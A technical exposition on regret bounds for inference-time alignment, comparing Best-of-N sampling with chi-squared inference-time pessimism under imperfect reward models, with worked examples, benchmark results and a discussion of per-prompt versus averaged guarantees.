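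The group argument is less general than this proof but avoids one of its problems. The framework assumes true rewards between 0 and R_max, and the proof's rewards can fall outside that range. Some are always negative, because r* averages to zero over the base policy's responses. Adding a constant to both r̂ and r* fixes this when the rewards are small, but they can be large. Suppose the rarest response has probability one in a million, K = 16, and the algorithm samples from the base policy. That response's reward in the proof is then about 1,000 ε(x), which fits on a scale from 0 to 1 only if ε(x) is at most about 0.001.

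In the group argument, every reward is either 0 or v, so the rewards stay within the allowed range whenever √(C(x)·ε²(x)) is at most R_max. No lower bound on regret can exceed R_max, because regret can't exceed the largest possible reward. The groups only need to have roughly equal probability, which is easy to arrange if the base policy doesn't concentrate on a few responses.

### From the base policy's responses to another policy's

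ε²(x) measures errors on the base policy's responses, but regret depends on errors on the responses of the comparator and the algorithm. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects them, as it does in the analysis of χPO. Write C(π; x) for the coverage coefficient of any policy π on prompt x, so that C(x) is short for C(π*; x). The average error under π is the same as an average under the base policy in which each response has weight π/π_ref:

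average of |r̂ − r*| under π = average of (π/π_ref) × |r̂ − r*| under π_ref

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average square of π/π_ref under the base policy is C(π; x), and the average square of r̂ − r* is ε²(x). Hence

average of |r̂ − r*| under π ≤ √(C(π; x)·ε²(x))

Theorists call this a change of measure. It is exact when the errors are proportional to π/π_ref. This holds in the group argument, where the reward model errs only on the good group and the comparator outputs only responses from that group. This is why the lower limit and the upper bounds have the same form.

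The inequality can also be very loose. On the blue-sky prompt, the comparator gives the full correct answer 80% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer 0.1 too low, so the average error under the comparator is 0.08. The inequality gives a bound of √(1.68 × 0.085), or about 0.38. Most of ε²(x) comes from the long wrong answer, which the comparator never gives.

### Three sources of regret

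Let J_r̂(π; x) be a policy's expected score under the reward model. Adding and subtracting such scores splits the regret into three parts:

- undervaluation of the comparator: J(π*; x) − J_r̂(π*; x)
- optimization gap: J_r̂(π*; x) − J_r̂(π̂; x)
- overvaluation of the algorithm's responses: J_r̂(π̂; x) − J(π̂; x)

The algorithm cannot affect how much r̂ undervalues the comparator, which is at most √(C(x)·ε²(x)) by the change of measure. The optimization gap involves only r̂, which the algorithm can query, so it can shrink the gap by searching harder, and even make it negative by finding responses that score higher than the comparator's. r̂ overvalues the algorithm's policy π̂ by at most √(C(π̂; x)·ε²(x)), with the algorithm's own coverage coefficient in place of the comparator's. Searching harder tends to increase this coefficient.

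For Best-of-N on the blue-sky prompt, the parts are:

| N | Undervaluation of comparator | Optimization gap | Overvaluation of algorithm's responses | Regret | Cauchy–Schwarz limit on overvaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.292 |
| 2 | 0.080 | −0.023 | 0.115 | 0.172 | 0.329 |
| 4 | 0.080 | −0.110 | 0.250 | 0.220 | 0.420 |
| 16 | 0.080 | −0.223 | 0.715 | 0.572 | 0.756 |
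| very large | 0.080 | −0.260 | 0.900 | 0.720 | 0.922 |

Going from one draw to two narrows the optimization gap and lowers the regret. After that, regret rises because the overvaluation grows faster than the gap shrinks, as Best-of-N returns the long wrong answer increasingly often. The overoptimization therefore comes entirely from the overvaluation. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is also much tighter at large N than at small N, because Best-of-N increasingly selects the response where r̂ is most wrong.

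The split suggests a way to reach the limit. Suppose an algorithm could make unlimited queries, and chose the policy with the highest expected r̂ among all policies with a coverage coefficient of at most K. Any comparator that also meets this condition was available to the algorithm, so the optimization gap can't be positive. The undervaluation and the overvaluation are each at most √(K·ε²(x)). The regret against every such comparator is therefore at most

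2 √(K·ε²(x))

Proposition 2.3 shows that no algorithm can guarantee less than an eighth of this regret bound. On the blue-sky prompt with K = 1.68, the chosen policy gives the short, full and wrong answers with probabilities 0.11, 0.64 and 0.25. Its regret is 0.165, slightly less than Best-of-N's lowest regret and far below the bound of 0.76.

Practical algorithms can make only a limited number of queries and can't search over all policies. Inference-time pessimism, which Huang, Block and colleagues propose in the same paper, replaces the cap on coverage with a penalty and gets a bound of the same order. Their analysis has a fourth part, for the difference between the algorithm's target policy and the policy it samples from with N draws. Enough queries make this part arbitrarily small.

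Hsu and colleagues instead split the regret by comparing both policies with the base policy. Their bound subtracts the algorithm's gain in r̂ over the base policy and adds a penalty of √(C(π̂; x)·ε²(x)) for moving away from the base policy. They argue that the earlier analysis obscures this trade-off because it depends too much on C(x), which is unknown in practice. Their own bound also contains C(x), in a term equal to √(C(x) − 1) times the sum of ε(x) and the root-mean-square score under r̂. This term doesn't vanish when the reward model is perfect, so the bound is better for comparing ways of weighting the responses to a prompt than for finding how small regret can be.

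### In what sense the guarantee covers every prompt

The upper bound holds for every prompt, but it is useful only if C(x)·ε²(x) is small. Regret on a scale from 0 to 1 can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more gives no information. With ε(x) = 0.1, √(C(x)·ε²(x)) is 0.2 when C(x) = 4 and 1 when C(x) = 100. The group argument shows that regret can be close to 1 in the second case, so a better proof would not give a useful guarantee there.

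For example, suppose a correct response has reward 1, a wrong one has reward 0, and the base policy is correct with probability p. A comparator that gives only the base policy's correct responses, in the same proportions, has C(x) = 1/p. The limit is then √(ε²(x)/p), so ε²(x) must be well below p for the guarantee to be useful.

A reward model that scores every response 0 is wrong exactly when the response is correct, so its mean squared error is p and the limit is 1, as expected for a model that contains no information. The same error can therefore be excellent on one prompt and useless on another. If the base policy is right half the time, an ε²(x) of 0.001 gives a limit of about 0.045. If it is right one time in a thousand, the model that scores everything 0 also has an ε²(x) of 0.001, and the limit is 1. A low error on a hard prompt may only mean that nearly all the responses are wrong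 and the reward model gives nearly everything a low score.

The guarantee can still be informative when the ideal policy has a large coverage coefficient, because it also applies to comparisons with policies that earn less reward. Suppose ε(x) = 0.1, the ideal policy earns 1 and has a coverage coefficient of 100, and another policy earns 0.8 with a coefficient of 4. An algorithm that caps coverage at 4 has a regret of at most 2 √(4 × 0.01) = 0.4 against the second policy, so it earns at least 0.4. This doesn't show whether it comes close to the ideal policy.

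The limit is also a worst case over all true rewards compatible with a given ε²(x), and actual reward models can make less harmful errors. Huang, Block and colleagues plotted four reward models' scores for about 20,000 responses that Gemma-2-2B, a small model, wrote to one GSM8K problem. With ARMO-RM, the best of the four, the highest-scoring correct response scored higher than every wrong one. Best-of-N with a large enough N would therefore answer that problem correctly, even if the reward model's scores were far from the true rewards of 0 and 1.

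## Which methods reach the limit on a single prompt?

An algorithm with only N queries can't search over every policy, so it may not reach the limit of √(C(x)·ε²(x)). Huang, Block and colleagues analyze two algorithms. Best-of-N reaches the limit, up to a logarithmic factor, if uniform coverage C∞(x) is close to C(x). Otherwise, its regret can be far above the limit. Inference-time pessimism, which they designed, reaches the limit up to a constant factor for any C∞(x), as long as its regularization strength β suits the prompt.

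### Best-of-N has only N to adjust

Theorem 3.1 of the paper bounds the regret of Best-of-N against any comparator. Up to constant factors,

per-prompt regret ≤ R_max C(x) log(R_max/ε(x))/N + √(N·ε²(x))

once N is at least about C(x) log(R_max/ε(x)). The C(x)/N term falls as N grows, because more draws are more likely to include a response as good as the comparator's. The √(N·ε²(x)) term rises, because more draws also turn up more responses that the reward model overvalues.

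To get the C(x)/N term, Huang, Block and colleagues compare Best-of-N with a hypothetical rejection sampler that uses the same N draws to imitate the comparator. The sampler goes through the draws in order, accepting each with probability proportional to π*/π_ref, so that accepted responses follow the comparator's distribution. A probability can't exceed 1, so the sampler must cap the ratio at some M. The cap discards at most a fraction C(x)/M of the comparator's probability, and the sampler then accepts about one draw in M. With N draws, M can be as large as about N/log(R_max/ε(x)), so the discarded fraction is about C(x) log(R_max/ε(x))/N. Best-of-N returns the draw that scores highest under r̂, so its score is at least as high as that of the sampler's response.

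The √(N·ε²(x)) term bounds how much the reward model overvalues the algorithm's responses. Best-of-N can return a response only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times the response's probability under the base policy. The ratio of Best-of-N's probability to the base policy's is therefore at most N, and so is Best-of-N's coverage coefficient. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound then gives √(N·ε²(x)).

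The two terms are equal when N is (R_max C(x) log(R_max/ε(x))/ε(x))^(2/3), and the bound becomes

per-prompt regret ≤ constant × (R_max C(x) ε²(x) log(R_max/ε(x)))^(1/3)

The Best-of-N bound shrinks like ε(x)^(2/3), more slowly than the limit, which shrinks like ε(x). If ε(x) falls by a factor of 1,000, so does the limit, but the Best-of-N bound falls by a factor of only about 100.

### Prompts on which Best-of-N misses the limit

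A better proof could not close this gap, because Theorem 3.2 gives prompts on which Best-of-N has regret of order ε(x)^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, even though the comparator's coverage coefficient is small.

When N is large, the danger is a rare response with an inflated score. Suppose the comparator always earns 1, and the base policy gives some bad response with probability 1/(2N). The reward model gives this response the top score of 1, but its true reward is 1 − √(N·ε²(x)). The mistake adds

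(1/(2N)) × N·ε²(x) = ε²(x)/2

to the mean squared error, which is only half of the error allowed. N draws include the bad response with probability at least 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39%, and Best-of-N returns it every time they do. The regret is therefore at least 0.39 √(N·ε²(x)), for any N up to 1/ε²(x).

When the number of draws N is small, an algorithm may not find any good responses. In one example, the responses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The base policy gives response i with probability 3/4^i, and the comparator gives it with probability 1/2^i, up to some cutoff beyond which the ratio between them stays constant. Only responses numbered above 10 have any true reward, about 1/2 each. The base policy gives one of these about once in a million draws, and the comparator gives one once in 1,024. An algorithm that makes 512 draws finds one with probability at most 1/2,048, which is half the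 comparator's rate, so its regret is at least 1/4,096, or 1/(8N). Replacing 10 with another number gives the same 1/(8N) bound for other values of N. This argument applies to every algorithm that returns one of its draws, even with a perfect reward model.

For any N, there is a prompt on which Best-of-N has regret of order 1/N or √N·ε(x), whichever is larger. This regret is smallest when N is about ε(x)^(−2/3), which makes it of order ε(x)^(2/3). For ε(x) = 0.01, the best N is about 22 and the regret is of order 0.046, compared with 0.01 for the limit.

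The theorem shows that nobody can choose a safe N from C(x) and ε(x) alone, because prompts with the same values of both can require different N. It doesn't show that Best-of-N fails on some single prompt at every N, since the prompt on which it fails can be different for each N.

### When Best-of-N is good enough

The guarantee improves if the comparator never gives a response much more often than the base policy does. Theorem 3.4 uses uniform coverage C∞(x), the largest value of π*/π_ref. If N is at least C∞(x), then up to constant factors,

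per-prompt regret ≤ R_max exp(−N/C∞(x)) + √(N·ε²(x))

The proof is the same as before, except that the imitation can now set its cap M to C∞(x), which discards none of the comparator's probability. The only remaining risk is that it accepts none of the N draws, and the chance of this falls exponentially with N. A modest N of C∞(x) log(R_max/ε(x)) is therefore enough, and it gives a regret of order

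√(C∞(x) ε²(x) log(R_max/ε(x)))

This matches the limit except that it has a logarithm and replaces C(x) with C∞(x), which can make the bound much larger. In the example with numbered responses, a cutoff at response 20 gives C(x) = 7 and C∞(x) of about 350,000. With ε(x) = 0.01, the limit is about 0.026, Theorem 3.1 gives about 0.15, and Theorem 3.4 gives a number above 1, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang, Block and colleagues consider the example realistic in one respect, because its comparator multiplies the base policy's probabilities by an exponential factor that grows with quality, and language models also compute their probabilities from exponentials.

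### How inference-time pessimism chooses a response

Best-of-N uses N both to search for good responses and to limit how far it moves from the base policy. Inference-time pessimism uses N only to search, and β limits the movement. It aims at the policy that maximizes

expected r̂ − (β/2) × (coverage coefficient − 1)

which is the chi-squared penalty from χPO, now applied to a single prompt with a given reward model. To find the best policy, set the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero. For every response that the policy uses, this gives r̂(x, y) − β π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) = λ, where λ is the same for all responses, and hence

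π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × max(0, (r̂(x, y) − λ)/β)

The policy drops every response that scores below λ and weights the others in proportion to how far they score above it. The value of λ must make the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it exactly is infeasible for a language model because it requires summing over all possible responses, so the algorithm estimates it.

The algorithm draws N responses, scores them, and finds the value λ̂ at which the average of max(0, (r̂ − λ̂)/β) over the draws is 1. Because this average decreases steadily as λ̂ rises, the algorithm can find λ̂ by sorting the scores and working through them once, which takes time proportional to N log N.

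Suppose it draws four responses with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. With β = 0.1, λ̂ is 0.65. The weights are then 0, 0, 1.5 and 2.5, which average 1. With β = 0.5, λ̂ is 0.1 and all four responses keep some weight. The table shows the resulting chances of choosing each response, treating these four as the only ones possible:

| Score under r̂ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism, β = 0.5 | 5% | 20% | 35% | 40% |
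| Pessimism, β = 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Highest score only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The algorithm then picks its response by rejection sampling on N fresh draws. It accepts each draw with probability w/M, where w is the draw's weight and M = (R_max − λ̂)/β is the largest weight any response could have. In the example, with β = 0.1 and R_max = 1, M is 3.5. A response that scores 0.9 has a 71% chance of acceptance, one that scores 0.8 has a 43% chance, and the other two have no chance. The algorithm returns the first response it accepts. If it accepts none of the N, it returns one further draw from the base policy.

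### The guarantee for pessimism

Theorem 4.1 states that, up to constant factors,

per-prompt regret ≤ √(C(x)·ε²(x)) + β C(x) + ε²(x)/β

as long as N is at least about (R_max/β) log(R_max/(β ε(x))). The last two terms are bias and overoptimization, as in the χPO bound, and the penalty again cancels the algorithm's own coverage coefficient.

Setting β = √(ε²(x)/C(x)) makes all three terms equal to √(C(x)·ε²(x)), so the regret matches the limit up to a constant. This takes about R_max √C(x)/ε(x) queries, times a logarithmic factor. The right β depends on C(x) and ε²(x), which vary from prompt to prompt and are usually unknown. Knowing them would be enough for pessimism to reach the limit, but not for Best-of-N.

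The bound contains no term that grows with N. More draws make λ̂ more accurate and make it less likely that the algorithm accepts nothing, but they don't change its target policy. That policy gives no response more than about 1 + R_max/β times as often as the base policy does, whereas for Best-of-N this factor can reach N. Huang, Block and colleagues call the bound's lack of growth with N scaling-monotonicity, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the name slightly overstates it. If the algorithm happens to beat the bound at a small N, its regret can increase as N grows, but not beyond the bound.

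Theorem 4.2 shows that matching the limit takes at least about 1/ε(x) queries. The proof reuses the numbered responses, with a reward that any algorithm needs many draws to find. If N is below about 1/ε(x), every algorithm has regret of order 1/N, ignoring logarithms, on some prompt with a small coverage coefficient. Pessimism's query count is close to this minimum, but the theorem doesn't settle whether its extra factor of √C(x) is necessary.

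### Why a KL penalty would need so many samples

Other researchers had already used rejection sampling to draw from the optimal policy under a KL penalty. That policy weights each response by exp(r̂(x, y)/β), so π/π_ref can be as large as about exp(R_max/β). Rejection sampling needs more draws as the largest ratio grows, so the number of draws can be exponential in R_max/β.

With R_max = 1 and β = 0.0025, the chi-squared ratio is at most 401, and exp(1/β) is about 10^174. The KL ratio can't exceed 1/π_ref(y | x), since no probability exceeds 1, but this limit is very large for long responses. If each token (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time) has probability 1/2, a 600-token response has a probability of about 10^−181, so the limit is about 10^181.

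The KL-regularized policy can miss the limit even with exact sampling. Huang, Block and colleagues cite the earlier analysis of χPO for this. The main construction in that analysis uses the same β for two prompts. The example below shows that a KL penalty can also fail on a single prompt, even with the best possible β.

### One case in numbers

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, C(x) = 16 and ε(x) = 0.01. Ignoring constant factors, the theorems give:

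| Method | N | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for any algorithm | any | 0.04 |
| Best-of-N, best N in Theorem 3.1 | 380 | 0.19 |
| Best-of-N, N far too large | 10,000 | 1 |
| Best-of-N, if C∞(x) is also 16 | 74 | 0.09 |
| Pessimism, β = 0.0025 | 400 × a logarithm | 0.04 |

The values of N for Best-of-N already include a factor of log(1/ε(x)), about 4.6. For pessimism, the logarithm is about 10.6, which raises the number of queries from 400 to roughly 4,200. Pessimism therefore needs about eleven times as many queries to reach its lower regret as Best-of-N uses at its best N. At N = 10,000, the overvaluation term √(N·ε²(x)) for Best-of-N is 1, so the bound no longer rules out any level of regret.

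The ranking stays the same when the explicit constants from the appendix proofs are included. With them, the bound is about 0.58 for Best-of-N, at N of about 1,050, and 0.13 for pessimism. But the proof for pessimism requires about 280,000 draws just to estimate λ. The algorithm probably needs far fewer, since the proof has to cover every possible distribution of scores.

All of these are worst-case bounds. To see what the methods do on an actual prompt, take one with C(x) = 16 and ε(x) = 0.01 and three kinds of response:

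| Response | Base policy | True reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Useless | 0.9374 | 0 | 0 |
| Useless but overvalued | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 |

The comparator always gives the good response and earns 0.25, so no method can have a regret above 0.25. C∞(x) is also 16.

Best-of-N with N = 74 almost always finds the good response and rarely draws the overvalued one, so its regret is 0.004. At N = 10,000, it draws the overvalued response 63% of the time and its regret is 0.16. As N grows further, the regret approaches 0.25.

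The target policy for pessimism with β = 0.0025 gives the good response 97% of the time and the overvalued one 3% of the time. Its regret approaches 0.008 as N grows. That is twice the regret of Best-of-N at N = 74, but it doesn't depend on stopping at the right N.

The KL-regularized policy does much worse. If β is small, it gives the overvalued response nearly all the time, because the exponential weights a score of 1 far more heavily than 0.25. If β is large, it mostly gives useless responses, as the base policy does. Its regret is lowest at β = 0.12, where it is 0.18, more than four times the limit of 0.04. As the overvalued response becomes rarer and ε(x) shrinks, this minimum falls only like √ε(x).

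### What the experiments found

Huang, Block and colleagues tested both algorithms on three sets of questions with checkable answers: the roughly 1,000 problems in the GSM8K test set, the college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects), and 512 harder problems from the MATH dataset. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They used several small language models as base policies and four reward models, the smallest of which was OASST.

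For each prompt and base policy, they generated about 20,000 responses, then drew 50 random subsets of N responses and ran both algorithms on each. Their version of pessimism differed slightly from the one in the theorem. It used the same responses to estimate λ and to choose an answer, and in some experiments it fell back on Best-of-N if it accepted no response. They attribute small dips in its accuracy at low β to this fallback.

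The table shows the results for Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, at N = 2^13 = 8,192. Each entry is the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base policy, with its standard error:

| Task and method | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimism | 0.9 ± 0.9 | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |
| GSM8K, Best-of-N | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |
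| MMLU, pessimism | −0.7 ± 4.8 | 14.3 ± 5.2 | 24.5 ± 5.6 | 21.1 ± 5.6 |
| MMLU, Best-of-N | −5.6 ± 5.5 | 7.6 ± 6.1 | 25.4 ± 6.1 | 16.2 ± 6.4 |
| MATH, pessimism | 3.4 ± 3.8 | 18.4 ± 4.0 | 41.5 ± 4.3 | 26.7 ± 4.0 |
| MATH, Best-of-N | 3.3 ± 4.0 | 15.4 ± 4.3 | 41.7 ± 4.4 | 21.7 ± 4.2 |

Pessimism scores higher in eight of the twelve pairs, but only the difference on GSM8K with OASST is clearly larger than the standard errors. Comparing the methods question by question might separate them better, since both answered the same questions and much of the error comes from some questions being harder than others. Huang, Block and colleagues also ran a small test on 128 open-ended requests from AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but the results were too noisy to tell the methods apart.

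The comparison also somewhat favors pessimism. The table uses the best β for pessimism, chosen after seeing the results, but fixes N at 8,192 for Best-of-N, which the theory predicts is often too large. Huang, Block and colleagues found that Best-of-N performed about as well as pessimism when N was well chosen. The table does support the claim that pessimism is safer when nobody knows how large N should be. On GSM8K with OASST, Best-of-N with N at 8,192 did worse than the base policy for all four base policies in the published tables, while pessimism did slightly better.

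With an accurate reward model, caution can reduce accuracy. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K with ARMO-RM, Best-of-N improved accuracy by 63.7% (± 1.8) and pessimism by 53.2% (± 1.8). On the one problem that Huang, Block and colleagues plotted, ARMO-RM ranked a correct response first, and they accept that their algorithm may be too conservative in such cases. Hsu and colleagues object mainly to this conservatism. They argue that if very high scores are rare on a prompt, linear weights leave too much probability on mediocre responses and waste much of the computation, so they adjust the weighting for each prompt.

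Binary rewards also make these tasks unusually favorable to Best-of-N. If the comparator is the base policy conditioned on a correct answer, then π*/π_ref is the same for every correct answer, so C∞(x) equals C(x). In this case, Best-of-N is within a logarithmic factor of the limit by Theorem 3.4. Huang, Block and colleagues expect a larger difference when quality comes in degrees, for example if graders score the reasoning in a proof as well as the final answer, but leave testing this to later work.

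Pessimism can also work without a chi-squared penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also finds that Best-of-N improves and then gets worse on GSM8K as N grows. The proposed method subtracts an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty from each response's score, then returns the response with the highest adjusted score. The supporting theory assumes that the true reward is a linear function of features with a Gaussian distribution. Under that assumption, the best of N draws is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations better than a typical draw, which is 3.0 for N = 100 and 4.3 for N = 10,000. A hundredfold increase in computation therefore adds little even with a perfect selector, while the risk from using a flawed reward model keeps growing. The paper proves that suitable pessimism strictly improves on Best-of-N in this setting.

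The ranking of the algorithms also depends on measuring quality by expected reward. Sriraman and Block show that, when the measure is win rate, selection with a chi-squared penalty can do much worse than an alternative they propose.

The experiments don't test the per-prompt guarantees directly, because the reported scores are averages over all the prompts in a task. Huang, Block and colleagues also used the same β for every prompt in a comparison, whereas the theorem's β depends on C(x) and ε²(x).

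## Can a guarantee of one kind be turned into the other?

Averaging a regret bound that holds on every prompt gives a bound on averaged regret. Turning an averaged guarantee into a per-prompt one is much harder, because low averaged regret limits how many prompts can have high regret but doesn't identify them. For unseen prompts, no finite dataset can provide a per-prompt guarantee without assumptions that link one prompt to another.

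### Averaging a per-prompt bound

With the right β for each prompt, inference-time pessimism has a regret of at most a constant times √(C(x)·ε²(x)). Its averaged regret is therefore at most the same constant times the average of √(C(x)·ε²(x)) over prompts from ρ. A developer rarely knows C(x) and ε²(x) for individual prompts, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates them:

average of √(C(x)·ε²(x)) ≤ √(average of C(x) × average of ε²(x))

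Offline theory already uses both averages. The average of C(x) is C(π*), the coverage coefficient in the χPO theorem. The average of ε²(x) is the reward model's mean squared error when the prompt comes from ρ and the response from the base policy, which is the error that training on independent examples reduces. Huang, Block and colleagues point out that their algorithms can therefore be combined with any training procedure that makes the average of ε²(x) small. This gives a guarantee for the whole process, from preference data to response.

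For example, suppose the developer fits r̂ to n comparisons by maximum likelihood, choosing from a class F of candidate reward functions that contains r*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of ε²(x) is then at most B log(|F|/δ)/n, where B depends only on R_max (exponentially, under the Bradley–Terry model). Substituting this gives

averaged regret ≤ constant × √(C(π*) × B log(|F|/δ)/n)

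Like the χPO bound, this bound grows with √C(π*) and shrinks like 1/√n. The χ²-RLHF bound has an extra term for generalizing a policy from the training prompts to new ones. This bound has no such term because pessimism runs separately on each prompt. Setting β to √(average of ε²(x)/C(π*)) for all prompts is enough to get this bound, though choosing β separately for each prompt can do better.

Comparisons reveal only reward differences, so r̂ may be off by a constant on any prompt. This is harmless, because adding a constant to all the scores on a prompt raises λ by the same amount and leaves pessimism's target policy unchanged. The constant can therefore be removed before measuring ε²(x). ε²(x) is then half the mean squared error in the reward difference between two of the base policy's responses, which comparisons do reveal.

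### When the averaged form is much looser

Cauchy–Schwarz loses nothing if ε²(x) is proportional to C(x), and a great deal if the prompts with poor coverage are not the ones with large errors. Suppose 99% of prompts are everyday questions with C(x) = 2 and ε²(x) = 0.01. The other 1% are hard problems with C(x) = 10,000, but a proof checker scores them without error. The average of √(C(x)·ε²(x)) is

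0.99 × √0.02 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.14

For the averaged form, C(π*) is about 102 and the average of ε²(x) is 0.0099, so the bound is √(102 × 0.0099), or about 1, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1. This form in effect multiplies the coverage of the hard problems by the errors on the everyday ones.

Still, a developer who knows only the two averages can't get a better bound. The errors might be concentrated where coverage is worst, with ε²(x) = k·C(x) for some constant k. Then √(C(x)·ε²(x)) is √k·C(x), and its average, √k·C(π*), equals the averaged form. The lower limit on regret applies on each prompt, so if the true rewards on different prompts can vary freely, no algorithm can guarantee much less regret than this.

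Very rare prompts can also make the averaged guarantee much looser. A prompt with probability one in a million and C(x) = 10 billion adds 10,000 to C(π*), although it can add at most one millionth to averaged regret. Changing the comparator to copy the base policy on that prompt fixes this, because C(x) is then 1 there and the comparator's average reward falls by at most one millionth.

### What fixing the prompt leaves out

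The remark by Sriraman and Block that fixing the prompt loses no generality is exactly right for the upper bound on their own algorithm. The algorithm picks at random among the top-scoring 1/M of the responses it draws, and its regret, measured in win rate, is at most a constant times

E_M(x) + M·ε_pw(x) + 1/N

Here ε_pw(x) is how often r̂ and r* disagree about which of two responses from the base policy is better, with half weight when only one of the two rewards has a tie. E_M(x) is the total amount by which the comparator's probabilities exceed M times the base policy's. For a fixed M and N, the bound is a sum of these terms, so its average is the sum of their averages, and Cauchy–Schwarz isn't needed. But the best M varies with the prompt, so a bound that uses the best M for each prompt may average to a value that no single M achieves.

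Averaging over prompts is less safe for lower bounds. A lower bound on a fixed prompt describes the regret under the true reward that is worst for the algorithm on that prompt. Averaging these bounds assumes that the worst rewards for all the prompts can occur at once. That may be impossible if the true reward has some structure across prompts, for instance if it is a linear function of a few features, and the averaged bound would then overstate the difficulty.

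Fixing the prompt also delays the need to assume independent prompts, but does not remove it. The averaged bound depends on the average error of r̂, and a theorem about training that gives a value for this error will usually assume that training prompts and new prompts come from the same ρ.

### From an average to a share of prompts

Now suppose a theorem gives only the averaged regret, A. If regret is never negative, Markov's inequality limits how many prompts can be bad:

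share of prompts with regret of at least t ≤ A/t

The reason is simple. If a share s of prompts have regret of at least t, those prompts alone contribute at least s × t to the average. Take the uneven algorithm from earlier, with a regret of 0.01 on 99% of prompts and 0.9 on the rest, so that A = 0.0189:

| Regret t | Markov's limit on the share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.9% | 1% |
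| 0.5 | 3.8% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 2.1% | 1% |

An algorithm with a regret of 0.0189 on every prompt would have the same limits, but its actual share would be zero in all three rows.

For a specific prompt x, the same reasoning gives a regret of at most A/ρ(x). If the prompt has probability one in a million, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 on it requires an averaged regret of at most one ten-millionth. Bounds on averaged regret typically shrink like 1/√n, so reducing the bound from 0.0189 to that level would take about 36 billion times as much data.

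Markov's inequality can fail if regret can be negative. If regret is −0.3 on half of all prompts and 0.3 on the other half, A is 0, and the formula would wrongly imply that no prompt has a regret of 0.3. If regret is never below −b, we can add b to every regret and apply the inequality to the results. The share of prompts with regret of at least t is then at most (A + b)/(t + b). With b = 0.3 and t = 0.3, this limit is 50%, which matches the true share in the example.

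Another repair is to compare the algorithm with the best response to each prompt, so that regret can't be negative. But the base policy may rarely give those responses, so C(π*) may be large, which would weaken the bound on A.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, use a comparator of this kind to study language models that act as their own reward models. The reward for a response is the logarithm of its probability under the current model, and the comparator always gives the most probable response. Let γ be the smallest gap, over all prompts, between the rewards of the most probable response and the runner-up. Every time an updated model gives some other response, it loses at least γ. So if it gives the comparator's response with probability 1 − η or less, its regret on that prompt is at least γη, and Markov's inequality shows that

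share of such prompts ≤ averaged regret/(γη)

With an averaged regret of 0.02, γ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the share is at most 40%. But γ is a minimum over all prompts, so a near tie on one prompt can make the bound useless for all of them. If the model gives its two likeliest responses to some prompt probabilities of 0.300 and 0.297, γ is at most about 0.01 and the limit on the share rises to at least about 2,000%. Fu and colleagues argue that exact ties are negligible in practice, but a near tie can make the bound just as useless. So even a statement about most prompts relies here on an assumption about every prompt. The regret is also measured using the model's own probabilities, so a low value doesn't imply that the responses are good.

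A third approach is to apply Markov's inequality to the reward-model error ε²(x) instead of the regret. This error is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, whatever the comparator. If its average over prompts is 0.0001, then at most 5% of prompts have an error above 0.002. On each of the others, the per-prompt theorem for pessimism limits regret to a constant times √(C(x) × 0.002), which is 0.09 times the constant if C(x) = 4. Combining the two kinds of theorem therefore gives a per-prompt guarantee on at least 95% of prompts without requiring regret to be nonnegative, but it doesn't identify the other prompts.

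### When the mix of prompts changes

Suppose a new group of customers arrives, and the prompts that are bad for the uneven algorithm rise from 1% to 30% of use. Its averaged regret becomes

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.277

This is nearly fifteen times the old value, while the algorithm with a regret of 0.0189 on every prompt stays at 0.0189.

The old average still limits the new one if regret is never negative and no prompt's probability grows by more than a factor of W. The new average is then at most W times the old one. In this example W is 30, so the new average is at most 30 × 0.0189, or 0.57. If the new distribution includes a prompt that the old ρ never produced, W is infinite and the limit disappears.

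Per-prompt bounds don't have this problem, since a developer can average the same bounds with the new weights. The guarantee for the whole process is more fragile, because its bound on the reward-model error comes from training under the old ρ. If r̂ is poor on the new prompts, the average of ε²(x) can also grow by a factor of 30. The regret bound then grows by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, even if C(π*) stays the same.

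### Why finite data can't cover every prompt

Suppose a prompt x has probability one in a million. A dataset of 10,000 independent prompts will miss it 99% of the time. Suppose x has two possible responses, equally likely under the base policy, and that one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0. If the rewards on other prompts give no information about x, a dataset without x looks the same whichever response is good. Every algorithm then has an expected regret of at least 1/2 on x in one of the two cases, even though the comparator's coverage coefficient is only 2. This adds at most one millionth to the averaged regret, so a strong averaged guarantee can still hold.

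Statisticians have proved a more general result of this kind for conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach a range to each prediction. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient that a drug will lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. In one common version of the method, the doctor fits a predictor to half the data and measures its errors on the other half. The range extends above and below each prediction by a margin at least as large as about 95% of those errors. A new patient's error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of the measured errors, so the range contains the true outcome at least 95% of the time, for any distribution of patients and outcomes.

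This 95% is an average over patients, so the range could be wrong for every patient under 25 if it is right often enough for older ones. A patient would prefer a 95% chance that the range is right given their own age, history and symptoms. Statisticians call this conditional coverage.

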